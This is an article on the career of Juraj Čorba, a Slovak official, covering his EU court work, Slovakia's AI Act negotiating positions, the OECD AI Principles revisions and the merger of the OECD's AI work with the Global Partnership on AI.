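# Juraj Čorba: Career in Slovak Digital Policy and International AI Governance

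## Education, legal career and entry into the digital ministry

Juraj Čorba is a Slovak lawyer and government official who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is a senior expert at the Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI), which is responsible for Slovakia's digital policy. Outside Slovakia, he is known mostly for his roles in two international bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy countries that compare policies and agree common standards. He has chaired its Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) since January 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allure and limits of global governance of AI* (2024), the notice of an event at which he spoke that November. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, an undated speaker page for an OECD event, lists him as co-chair of the Global Partnership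 on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that combined its work with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024.

The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, a longer and also undated profile on the organisation's AI policy website, describes his job at the ministry as an "expert position". He is not a minister or an ambassador. The OECD's speaker page credits him with leading Slovakia's negotiations on the EU's AI Act and on the Council of Europe's AI convention "on expert level". In EU lawmaking, experts from the national governments negotiate a draft article by article in working parties of the Council of the EU, the institution in which those governments adopt laws. Ambassadors take up whatever the experts could not settle, and ministers take the formal decision. An expert can have a large say in the wording, but argues a position that superiors in the capital have approved and does not cast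 the vote.

### Studies and the post of government agent

According to his OECD profile, Čorba studied law and political science at Comenius University in Bratislava and at the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, part of the University of London. None of his official biographies lists degrees or years of study, or specifies which subject he studied at each institution. He presumably studied law in London, since the institute specialises in it.

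Court records independently confirm that Čorba next served as Slovakia's agent before the Court of Justice of the EU in Luxembourg, the lawyer who represents the state there. The post was still new, because Slovakia came under the court's jurisdiction only when it joined the EU on 1 May 2004. In 2003 the Slovak Ministry of Justice was still proposing to take on the work, arguing that it already ran an office for Slovak cases at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

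The Slovak Ministry of Justice's 2007 draft statute for the agent's office, *Štatút Kancelárie zástupcu Slovenskej republiky pred súdmi Európskych spoločenstiev*, is the best guide to what the job involved at the time. The ministry wrote in its cover report, the *Predkladacia správa*, that it wanted the rules to reflect practical experience in court. Under the draft, the justice minister appointed the agent after a selection procedure. Candidates needed a master's-level law degree, English or French, and previous practice in European Community law, as most EU law was then called. Čorba held the post by mid-2007, so these requirements don't prove his own qualifications, but they indicate what the government was looking for.

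Much of the work concerned disputes that had begun in other countries. When a national court is unsure what an EU rule means, it can ask the Court of Justice, and every member state may then submit written observations on how the question should be answered. The Slovak agent passed each question to the ministries concerned. A ministry that wanted Slovakia to take part had to explain why and outline an argument, which the agent could develop into a submission. Slovakia could also intervene in a case between other parties to support one side. Ministries had ten working days to alert the agent to such a case. The agent then drafted the statement with their help and took part in the proceedings, with ministry experts at the hearing if necessary.

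The agent also defended Slovakia when the European Commission accused it of breaking EU law. In these infringement cases, the Commission first sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion. Under the 2007 draft, the foreign ministry handled the replies and the agent assisted. If the Commission went to court, the agent received the action and ran the defence. In a case from after Čorba's time, the EU's top court ruled against Slovakia in 2013 over a landfill site near Žilina that was operating without the plan EU law required (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018). The Commission concluded that Slovakia had still not complied, and in 2016 it decided to sue again and ask for financial penalties.

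Only the government as a whole could decide to bring an action or an appeal. The agent needed the justice minister's consent for most other steps, apart from routine procedural moves in cases already under way. The agent also chaired a commission of representatives from the ministries and other public bodies, which was to meet at least once every two months. Disagreements that the commission could not resolve went to ministers. Much of the job was therefore getting departments to agree on a position before a deadline in Luxembourg. Negotiating at expert level is similar, since the official also speaks for the state on a position that others have approved.

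The post still exists in a somewhat different form. The Slovak Ministry of Justice's *Postupy pre zastupovanie Slovenskej republiky pred súdmi Európskej únie* (2023), the current rules on representation, requires the holder, called the chief agent, to have at least three years' practice in EU law. The chief agent can propose that another lawyer in the office take a particular case.

### The cases that name him

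The earliest judgment showing Čorba in the post is the European Court of Justice's *Skoma-Lux sro v. Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007), which followed a hearing on 26 June 2007. The customs office in Olomouc had fined Skoma-Lux, a Czech wine importer, for giving the wrong tariff classification for a red wine, Kagor VK, on several dates between March and May 2004. The Czech Republic joined the EU during that period, but the EU did not publish its customs regulation in Czech in the Official Journal, its legal gazette, until 27 August. The company argued that the authorities could not hold it to rules that the EU had not yet published in Czech.

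Slovakia had joined on the same day and under the same terms, so the answer would apply to Slovak firms too. The Czech, Latvian and Swedish governments held that the rules could be enforced only if they had been published in the national language. Estonia and Poland wanted the Court to consider whether a firm could have learnt of the rules another way, such as online. On 11 December 2007 the Court ruled that the authorities could not enforce an unpublished regulation against individuals or companies, even those that knew its contents. The judgment lists J. Čorba as agent for the Slovak government but does not summarise the Slovak argument.

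His other well-documented case is closer to his later field. In 2006 Ireland asked the Court to annul a directive on data retention, the storage of records about people's phone calls and internet use. Slovakia joined on Ireland's side, and the notice of the judgment in the Official Journal of the European Union (2009) lists Čorba as Slovakia's only agent. The defendants were the European Parliament and the Council, supported by Spain, the Netherlands, the Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

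The dispute was over who had the power to pass such a law, not over privacy. The Irish Times, in *Ireland in court challenge to terror directive*, reported that neither Ireland nor Slovakia objected in principle to storing phone data. Both had opposed the directive in the Council, where it passed by majority vote, and argued that it needed unanimity, which would have given each of them a veto. Whether it did depended on the legal basis. The EU had passed the directive under its ordinary treaty powers, of the kind it uses for the single market, whereas Ireland saw it as a measure of police and judicial cooperation. *ECJ first hearing on data retention case* (2008), a report by the digital rights network EDRi, covered the hearing in the summer of 2008. Ireland and Slovakia lost on 10 February 2009, when the Court held that the legal basis was correct, as Agence Europe's *Data retention directive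 founded on appropriate legal basis* (2009) reported the same day.

Court records from a dispute over carbon emissions help to date the end of his term. Slovakia sued the Commission in February 2007 over its emissions quota. It dropped the case when the Commission raised the quota from 30.9 to 32.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, though Slovakia had first asked for 41.3 million, according to Space Daily's *Slovakia halts EU legal challenge over CO2 emissions*. In November 2007 Slovakia applied to join a similar action by Estonia, whose planned allowances the Commission wanted to cut by 47.8 per cent. Slovakia filed no statement and made no claims, but the Court of First Instance recorded in *Estonia v Commission* (2009) that J. Čorba had represented it "initially" and B. Ricziová "subsequently". The Court of First Instance (2009) noted the same change in a parallel case brought by Poland.

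Čorba therefore handed over to Ricziová between November 2007 and 23 September 2009, the date of the Estonian judgment. The data retention notice lists only his name, which suggests a date later in that period but does not prove it. His start date is harder to establish. Via Iuris, a Slovak legal association, held a conference in October 2006, and the contents list of its proceedings, *Európske súdne inštitúcie* (2017), includes a paper by Juraj Čorba on the Community dimension of judicial protection. He was evidently working on EU law by the time of the conference, but the list gives no job titles.

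### Private practice and a graphic novella

Private practice is the least documented stage of Čorba's career. His OECD profile lists him as a former private legal counsel specialising in "EU economic regulatory affairs", a broad label that can cover areas from competition law to energy or telecoms regulation. According to the OECD speaker page, he held a licence. Neither source includes a firm, a client or a date. He probably did this work between the Luxembourg post and his arrival at the ministry in 2021, though some of it may have come earlier.

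In 2019 Čorba published a graphic novella, *Všetky tie svety* (*All These Worlds*). He wrote the script, and Dávid Marcin was his co-author. The two main characters, known only as He and She, are highly qualified professionals who analyse the messages of Helios, the pseudonymous founder of a movement against technology. According to the Slovak Literary Centre, his followers spread his teachings through social networks and 3D holograms, and the messages have a strange effect on some recipients. As the exhausting work goes on, the pair begin to notice that something is not quite right.

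Čorba's official biographies present the book as a work about the professional and moral challenges of AI, while the Literary Centre's summary mentions only "the latest technology". Čorba's own account falls between the two. In *Can humans adapt to their own creations?* (Liptáková, 2019), an interview with The Slovak Spectator, he said that he had wanted to tell a story of personal transformation in a contemporary setting. He also said that he had come across AI, machine learning and augmented reality about two and a half years before the interview, which would be around the end of 2016. They interested him from legal, ethical and social points of view, he said, because he was a lawyer with a background in the social sciences.

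### The move to the ministry, and how far to trust the biographies

Čorba has worked on the AI agenda in the ministry's Digital Agenda Section since 2021. The year comes from ITAPA's *Juraj Čorba*, a short speaker biography from a Slovak conference on digital technology in public administration. The Spectator interview shows that he had already been interested in AI for several years by 2021. Because the interview took place two years before the move, it cannot show why he left private practice for government or whether he moved directly from one to the other.

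Most of what is known about Čorba's career comes from biographies such as ITAPA's, which differ in what they include and how current they are.

| Biography | Date | Studies | Novella | AI Act negotiations | Role in AIGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD profile | Undated | Subjects and both institutions | Yes | "is leading" | Member |
| Oxford Martin School | November 2024 | Subjects and both institutions | Yes | "is leading" | Chair since January 2024 |
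| OECD speaker page | Undated | Subjects only | No | "has led on expert level" | Chair |
| ITAPA | Undated | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

According to all four sources, Čorba is a lawyer who works at the ministry and used to represent Slovakia before the EU courts. Only ITAPA gives the year he joined the ministry. The OECD and Oxford texts sometimes shorten the ministry's name to "Ministry of Informatisation", but this is the same ministry.

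"Is leading" is out of date, since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, five months before the Oxford event. The OECD profile is also out of date in listing him as a member of AIGO. The same page links to a May 2024 article he co-wrote, published four months after he became chair. The speaker page has better wording on both points.

The agreement between the biographies is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Oxford text follows the OECD profile almost sentence for sentence, with the chairmanship added, so the two probably share a source, and speakers often supply such texts themselves. Independent sources confirm the Luxembourg post (the court records) and the novella (the Spectator interview and the Literary Centre's summary). Only the biographies mention his studies and private practice, and only ITAPA gives the year he entered the ministry.

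## Negotiating AI rules for Slovakia

The OECD speaker page credits Čorba with leading Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on the AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024. The AI Act negotiations left by far the most documents, almost all of which name Slovakia rather than Čorba.

### The AI Act, from proposal to adoption

The process began on 21 April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI rules, published in Slovak as *Návrh nariadenia Európskeho parlamentu a Rady, ktorým sa stanovujú harmonizované pravidlá* (2021). In the Council, the proposal went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, which is chaired by the government holding the Council's six-month presidency. According to a Council progress report, Portugal held several meetings and workshops on the proposal before July 2021, and Slovenia continued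 them.

The Commission presented the text to delegations in batches. Its slides covered technical standards on 12 October and governance on 26 October. A civil liberties group obtained the slides and listed them in Statewatch's *Justice sector and high-risk systems*. Written comments on the first 29 articles were also due on 26 October. Each government filled in a table with three columns for the Commission's wording, the government's proposed wording and its reasons. Officials then merged the replies. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from November, combines comments from 17 states, including Slovakia. A second merged table, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), covers the later articles and has comments from 21 states.

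The presidency used these comments to write a compromise text, and the cycle started again. In the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the incoming Czech presidency asked for views on the main disputes before drafting its next version. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2022) gives the format of the 5 July 2022 meeting as "1+1", presumably one delegate at the table and one behind. An attaché based in Brussels often takes the first seat, while the expert from the capital sits alongside or sends instructions.

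Delegations had less room to argue for changes with each draft. For the meeting on 29 September, the presidency asked for comments and each delegation's "strongest points", according to the cover note to the third compromise (Council of the EU, 2022). By 25 October it was asking only for outstanding issues, according to the note on the fourth (Council of the EU, 2022). An expert who wanted a change therefore had to get the ministries at home to agree on it early, and then find allies before the next draft.

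Ministers adopted the Council's common position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. The legal news site JD Supra noted that this position narrowed the definition of AI to systems based on machine learning or on logic and knowledge, to distinguish them from simpler software. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The two institutions then negotiated in trilogues, closed meetings with the Commission where the Council presidency represents all the member governments. National experts could then influence the result only by shaping the presidency's instructions.

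The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the member states' ambassadors endorsed it on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved the text in March and the Council in May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024. According to the law firm CMS, the EU published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### What Slovakia asked for

Slovakia's first full set of comments, circulated on 3 November 2021, is public in another Council of the EU working paper also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The comments open with a general scrutiny reservation, which formally signals that a government has not finished examining a proposal. Slovakia complained that the deadline was too short to draft amendments, so it sent only comments.

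Many of Slovakia's objections were legal. It wanted the Council's legal service to check whether the treaties gave the EU enough power to regulate AI in areas such as justice, education and national security. It hoped to prevent successful court challenges like those the EU had already faced over data flows and data retention. Čorba knew data retention well because he had represented Slovakia in the failed 2006 challenge to the data retention directive. The Court struck that directive down in 2014, in a later case about privacy. Any EU lawyer in Bratislava would have known about both successful challenges, so the passage is weak evidence of Čorba's involvement.

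The proposal treated AI much like a product that must pass safety checks, often against technical standards written by private bodies. Slovakia argued that such standards could not always protect health and fundamental rights. It also proposed a separate legal category for people affected by an AI system who are neither its users nor consumers, since the draft might leave them unprotected. Slovakia considered the draft's definition of AI too broad because it would cover ordinary automation software.

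The draft AI Act excluded people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Slovakia thought such use could be just as risky, and wanted the EU either to cover it or to confirm that national governments could regulate it. More than two years later, Slovakia's *SK Statement on the AI Act* (2024), attached to the minutes of the ambassadors' meeting of 2 February, recorded the government's view that nothing in the Act prevents member states from regulating such use. The statement did not change the Act's text, so Slovakia had not obtained the explicit wording it wanted. In the same statement, Slovakia also urged the Commission to clarify the definition of AI further, in line with the OECD's work.

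Slovakia put more effort into who would enforce the law. It distributed a non-paper, an informal discussion document, in December 2021 and held expert workshops from 6 to 8 September 2022. The *Non-paper on AI Governance* (2022), by Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia, followed on 18 October. The five governments wanted a central pool of independent experts and permanent EU-level support for national authorities, which would otherwise have to assess complex systems alone. They also wanted the AI Board or the Commission to monitor systemic risks from AI systems interacting with one another, much as the European Systemic Risk Board does for finance. They warned that governance structures "tend to last" and would be hard to reform later.

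The final Act includes a scientific panel of independent experts whom member states can call on. The five governments had proposed a similar arrangement, although the similarity alone does not show that their paper led to the panel. The workshops and the joint paper are the clearest evidence that Slovakia tried to lead on part of the legislation.

It is uncertain how much of this was Čorba's work. Neither the November 2021 comments nor the joint paper names an official. MIRRI (2024) described the negotiations in a press release as the ministry's task, while the biographies identify him as the expert who led them. He probably drafted or approved much of the Slovak material, but no sentence or idea can be credited to him specifically. The ministry also received advice from CERAI, its standing commission on AI ethics and regulation, which adopted an opinion on banned and high-risk uses in March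 2022 (CERAI, 2022). The opinion was not a government position.

Čorba also took part in debates in Slovakia. ITAPA's *Discussion "Regulation of AI"* lists him on a panel with Michal Číž of the innovation group SAPIE, Tomáš Jucha of the American Chamber of Commerce and Matúš Mesarčík, a specialist in AI law and ethics at the Kempelen Institute. ITAPA's *Discussion of invited guests* lists him on another panel, which included the AI researchers Igor Farkaš and Peter Sinčák. Both pages are undated, and neither records what he argued.

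### General-purpose AI and the Reflection Group

The Commission's proposal did not cover general-purpose AI, as the law firm William Fry pointed out in *Council of the EU publishes new compromise text*. Its obligations depended on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider was supposed to specify. In its 2021 comments, a year before the release of ChatGPT, Slovakia noted that sometimes only the customer further down the chain knows what a system is for, so holding a single company responsible can be unfair or useless. Slovakia called for new forms of shared liability. It also said that if the EU meant to exclude open-source libraries and "general purpose" software, the text should say so clearly.

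That request for clarity did not commit Slovakia to either side. The Slovenian presidency soon added an article saying that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. The French presidency issued a new text on 13 May 2022. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), it deleted that article and imposed some obligations on general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. The working party discussed the text four days later, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported.

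The hardest argument, at the end of 2023, was over foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. Some governments wanted to limit the rules to transparency requirements, and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) backed them on 23 November. A Council note for the fifth trilogue still listed foundation models and governance as open topics. The final Act requires documentation from providers of general-purpose models, and also requires risk assessments from those whose models pose systemic risks. There appears to be no public record of which side Slovakia took in those last weeks.

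Čorba also chaired a "Reflection Group of European policy makers" on general-purpose AI and foundation models, according to his OECD profile and the speaker page. Both biographies say that The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, provided operational support, which could mean anything from arranging meetings to preparing papers.

There appears to be no public member list, founding date, meeting record or report for the Group, and its purpose is known only from its name. Čorba's role as chair suggests that other European policymakers, or at least the organisers, took him seriously on the subject, but it does not show that the Group influenced the law.

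The Future Society, which supported the discussion group, also campaigned for the AI Act. Three days before the ambassadors' decision, it published *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), which urged member states to approve the text. A non-profit can properly do both, but without dates or a membership list for the group, outsiders cannot tell whether The Future Society was helping to convene the officials it was trying to persuade.

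### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its Committee on AI drafted the Framework Convention between 2022 and 2024. Government delegates negotiated the text in Strasbourg. Countries from outside Europe, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, took part, and civil society groups and companies contributed as observers. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

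In November 2022 the EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the treaty on the EU's behalf, because the treaty overlapped with the AI Act. A Slovak expert therefore had to help settle a common EU position in Brussels as well as follow the talks in Strasbourg. Čorba's biographies do not mention any proposal he made in either place.

The AI Act places detailed duties directly on companies and public bodies, with fines for breaking them. The Framework Convention binds only the states and organisations that ratify it, and leaves them to decide how to carry out its general principles, such as transparency, accountability and equality. It applies fully to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For the rest of the private sector, each party must address the risks but can choose to apply the treaty's principles directly or take other measures. The treaty does not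 cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. It enters into force only about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

### The Global Digital Compact

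UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The compact is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and AI is only one part of it. Governments agreed to create an international scientific panel to assess evidence about AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others would meet. In August 2025, the General Assembly set the panel's size at 40 experts and scheduled meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

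The speaker page is the only evidence for Čorba's part, and it does not specify whether he worked on the AI passages or on the whole text, which also covers internet access and data. The working party that examined the AI Act heard a presentation on the Dialogue on 28 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementation of the GDC* (2026).

### The AI Board and Radoslav Štefánek

After the AI Act became law, the work moved from drafting the rules to applying them. Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and governments and helps national authorities apply the rules consistently. At its eighth meeting, in 2026, members discussed a code of practice for labelling AI-generated content and progress in setting up national authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

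Radoslav Štefánek is the Slovak known to have served on the European AI Board. He wrote of serving on it in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), an article for the American Chamber of Commerce in Slovakia (AmCham Slovakia). He has been the government's plenipotentiary for AI since 2025, according to ITAPA's *1on1 Interview* (2026). His position is more political than Čorba's. *Záväzok Slovenska k ochrane detí na internete v ére umelej inteligencie* (Štefánek, October 2025) also gives his title as state secretary, a rank just below minister. He previously ran the state railways, according to an AmCham Slovakia biography (2026).

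Štefánek also works on domestic policy, and wrote in the same article that Slovakia was in the last phase of preparing its national AI law. The draft had been due to take effect on 1 January 2026 and would make the ministry (MIRRI) the main regulator, according to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*. MIRRI's 2025 AI strategy, *Vízia AI pre Slovensko*, rejects building Slovak foundation models from scratch as expensive and risky, and plans to adapt leading foreign models using state data. Slovakia would then be a customer deciding what someone else's general-purpose system is for, a position it had raised concerns about in its 2021 comments.

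None of Čorba's official biographies mentions a seat on the AI Board, and his record as a negotiator is not evidence that he held one. It is unclear who represented Slovakia on the board before Štefánek's appointment.

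## Chairing AI work at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

Čorba became chair of AIGO in January 2024, a month after the EU institutions reached their deal on the AI Act. He had argued for Slovakia's position in Brussels, but as chair he had to help several dozen governments agree on non-binding texts.

### How AIGO works

AIGO dates from March 2022, according to the OECD's timeline of its AI work. The OECD formed it by turning an informal expert group on national AI policies into an official body. Member governments nominate the delegates, who are mostly the officials responsible for AI policy at home, according to the OECD's description of the working party. The European Commission and four groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also take part. AIGO directs the OECD's work on AI policy, which includes comparing national strategies,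 collecting data and helping governments apply the OECD AI Principles.

Two bodies rank above AIGO. The Digital Policy Committee covers digital policy as a whole, and the OECD Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, is the organisation's highest decision-making body. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, usually writes the first draft of a text. AIGO delegates then discuss and amend it before passing it to the committee for approval. An ordinary report may need no further approval, but a formal standard such as the OECD AI Principles must also go to the Council, which sometimes meets at the level of ministers.

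The OECD's founding convention requires its members to agree before the organisation makes a recommendation, and its committees and working parties generally follow the same practice, so one government can hold up a text. The expert groups that advise AIGO have looser rules because they make no official decisions. Their terms of reference allow "rough consensus", in which a majority agrees and only a minority objects (OECD, 2024). The experts are unpaid, and each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Čorba belonged to two of the groups, one on risk and accountability and the other on AI futures, according to his OECD profile.

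A chair in this system mainly influences procedure. He can work with the secretariat on the agenda, decide when a dispute needs more time and suggest a compromise that nobody will block. He cannot adopt a text himself or overrule a delegation. He shares the preparatory work with a bureau, a smaller group of delegates. In June 2024, AIGO's bureau consisted of Slovakia, twelve other countries (among them the United States, Japan and Germany) and the EU, according to a concept note by GPAI (2024).

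OECD bodies generally elect their chairs from among the delegates for one-year terms, and can re-elect them. There appears to be no public account of Čorba's election or of any rival candidates. It is also unclear whether he is still chair. The latest dated evidence that he held the post is from the Oxford event of November 2024. In a declaration the following month, GPAI ministers called Slovakia the "2024 Chair" of AIGO, which fits a one-year term but does not rule out re-election.

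### Two revisions of the OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles are the most important text that AIGO oversees. They are set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, on subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Ukraine, had signed up to it.

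The change with the most direct effect on legislation, a new definition of an AI system, came before Čorba took the chair. The Digital Policy Committee approved it on 16 October 2023, in a joint session with AIGO, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, so it can qualify even if nobody has written its goals down. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and recognised that some systems keep changing after release.

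The OECD (2024) noted in an April report to its Council that both the AI Act and the Framework Convention took up the updated definition. Čorba was negotiating both texts for Slovakia, which had complained in 2021 that the EU's draft definition was too broad. He had good reason to follow the OECD's work on the wording, but there is no public evidence that he contributed to it.

The broader revision of May 2024 took place while he was chair, though others had begun the work. When the Council adopted the Principles in 2019, it asked for a report on them within five years. AIGO's delegates received a questionnaire for that report in December 2023, the month before he became chair. The report, dated 24 April 2024, found that the Principles were still fit for purpose overall but needed updating, particularly because of generative AI. Ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May.

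Several of the changes concern problems that can arise once a system is in use. Under the revised Principles, developers and users should address the risks of deliberate or accidental misuse and of uses the maker did not intend. If a system threatens to cause undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely. Another addition covers false and misleading information amplified by AI, with a proviso about freedom of expression. Slovakia had raised a problem similar to unintended uses in 2021, when it questioned the EU's reliance on a product's "intended purpose". By 2024 the spread of chatbots had made that problem obvious to most governments, so the similarity is weak evidence of Slovak influence.

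The revision also clarified what people should be told about an AI system, including its capabilities and limitations. It explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability for the first time. It called for companies to cooperate with their suppliers and users on responsible conduct throughout a system's life, and for governments to work together so that their AI rules are compatible.

The OECD credits the Digital Policy Committee, working through AIGO, with both the report and the proposed amendments. Čorba presumably chaired the discussions in which delegates settled the final wording. Without public minutes, there is no way to tell whether he resolved difficult disagreements or mostly guided a nearly finished text to completion.

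### The co-authored post and two talks

On 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after the ministers' decision, Čorba and three co-authors published *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an OECD blog post about the revision. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* identifies one co-author, Yoichi Iida, as chair of the OECD's digital committee. The other two, Audrey Plonk and Karine Perset, were OECD officials.

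The post defends the Principles' lack of legal force on the grounds that countries differ in culture and economic circumstances, and a non-binding text lets each of them adapt its laws at a manageable pace. It still treats adoption as a strong commitment, since governments are expected to write new rules or change old ones to match. But a government that does very little faces no penalty. The OECD monitors progress largely through a survey in which governments report their own policies. As of January 2024, its database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD report. That total is much better evidence that governments have been very active than that the Principles have made AI systems safer.

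The post puts most weight on interoperability, meaning national rules that "may be different but not conflicting". Its main example is shared definitions. If two countries define an AI system the same way, a company can at least expect the same product to count as AI in both. It may still face quite different duties, because the definition only settles what a law covers. The post partly accepts this, and concludes that the Principles' effect will depend on how each country interprets them and builds them into its own regulation.

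According to the post, the Principles deal with "tangible" problems such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations, while the OECD examines hypothetical scenarios separately by studying likely developments in the medium term. Čorba's place in the AI futures group suggests that he was interested in that work too. The post also says that the OECD prefers specific terms such as fairness and transparency to the word "ethics" because ethics is subjective and depends on values that vary between cultures. Fairness arguably varies between cultures as well, which the post does not discuss.

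A disclaimer states that the views in the post belong solely to its authors and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries. Even so, the post stays very close to the official line. The OECD announcement of the revision also promises a "blueprint" for global interoperability and points to the international use of its definitions. Because the post has four authors, two of them on the OECD's staff, no single argument can safely be credited to Čorba, and the post is better evidence of positions he was willing to put his name to.

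Čorba also spoke to the OECD's Competition Committee in June 2024, and gave the opening speech at the Oxford event on 27 November. A panel discussion followed with Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Sam Daws and Henry de Zoete, two advisers to the university's AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford Martin School's notice lists the organisers' questions for the discussion, such as what the UN can realistically achieve and whether competing blocs will emerge, but does not record Čorba's answers. The organisers may also have written the title, which refers to the "limits" of global governance.

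### The merger with GPAI

GPAI began in 2020 as an initiative led by Canada and France, and its membership overlapped heavily with the OECD's. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with the two countries that was due to end in December 2023. Members could not agree on a replacement that year, so they extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024, which gave them six more months to decide on GPAI's future.

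A working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May. It gave GPAI's Executive Council the choice of keeping GPAI's existing structure and moving its secretariat out of the OECD, or merging with the OECD's work on AI and keeping the GPAI name. On 7 March the Executive Council chose the merger. At a meeting of GPAI's ministers in New Delhi on 3 July, members reached a consensus on the new partnership, as the Indian government announced in the Press Information Bureau's *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024).

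Part of the case for merging was financial. One secretariat would replace two that did similar work, and members outside the OECD would pay a proposed annual fee of €20,000, compared with the €54,000 that members had been contributing to GPAI's secretariat. The risk was that countries outside the OECD would become junior partners in a body run from its headquarters. GPAI's concept note therefore put all members on an "equal footing", with no distinction between them in discussions, decisions or the admission of new members. GPAI added further wording on equality and control of the budget after one member asked for it, so at least one government was evidently worried. The guarantee is limited, however, because the budget the partnership approves becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, and the OECD's rules of procedure apply.

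By December 2024 the partnership had 44 members, including India, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, which do not belong to the OECD. The concept note divided the work among four bodies.

| Body | Who takes part | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers of all members | Gives overall direction, endorses the Plenary's decisions and adopts a declaration, normally once a year |
| Plenary | Delegates of all members | Approves the work programme, reports and new members; meets at least twice a year |
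| Steering Group | Interested members, stakeholder groups and leading experts | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but takes no decisions |
| Expert community | Specialists from government, business, academia and civil society | Advises the other bodies and proposes projects |

### Who held the co-chairmanship

The concept note made India and Slovakia co-chairs of the Plenary for the rest of 2024, India as chair of GPAI and Slovakia as chair of AIGO. Čorba's position at the OECD had therefore brought his country a leading role in a second organisation, which is the most concrete result of his chairmanship on record. Serbia, as GPAI's incoming chair, was already due to be a co-chair in 2025. The Plenary was to choose the second co-chair in November, and Slovakia took the position.

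The OECD's speaker page calls Čorba himself "Co-Chair of the Global Partnership on AI". Under the concept note, however, the Plenary picks its chairs from among the member countries and the EU, so a government holds the office. GPAI's (2024) record of the Council meeting in Belgrade on 4 December names Serbia and the Slovak Republic as the 2025 co-chairs. It lists Ivan Ivančin, a state secretary at Čorba's ministry, as the head of Slovakia's delegation. The list omits Čorba, but it covers only heads of delegation, the secretariat and the expert centres.

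Both descriptions can be accurate. A state secretary would normally represent Slovakia among ministers, while an expert who already chaired AIGO could run the Plenary and the Steering Group with a counterpart from the other co-chairing country. If Čorba did that work, "co-chair" is a reasonable shorthand for his role, but no public record of a Plenary meeting confirms that he presided.

The Belgrade meeting also illustrates what chairing by consensus involves. When someone suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the final declaration, the Serbian minister in the chair replied that the negotiators had not fully agreed on the point, and kept to their text. Everyone had to wait for one delegation to get its government's approval before she could declare that text adopted.

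### The Bratislava summit

GPAI members agreed in the Belgrade Declaration (GPAI, 2024) to meet again in Bratislava in 2025. Ivančin said in Belgrade that Slovakia wanted to continue its leading role in global AI governance, according to RTVS's *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*.

Ministers met sooner than that, in Paris. Tanjug's *Djuric, French ambassador discuss GPAI ministerial meeting* (2025) gave the date as 9 February, the day before the French government's AI Action Summit opened. France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers, heads of state*. In the Government of Serbia's *Serbia among pioneers in development of new technologies*, Serbia's foreign minister described France as a third country chairing GPAI, possibly because it co-hosted this meeting, but the Council record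 names only two chairing countries.

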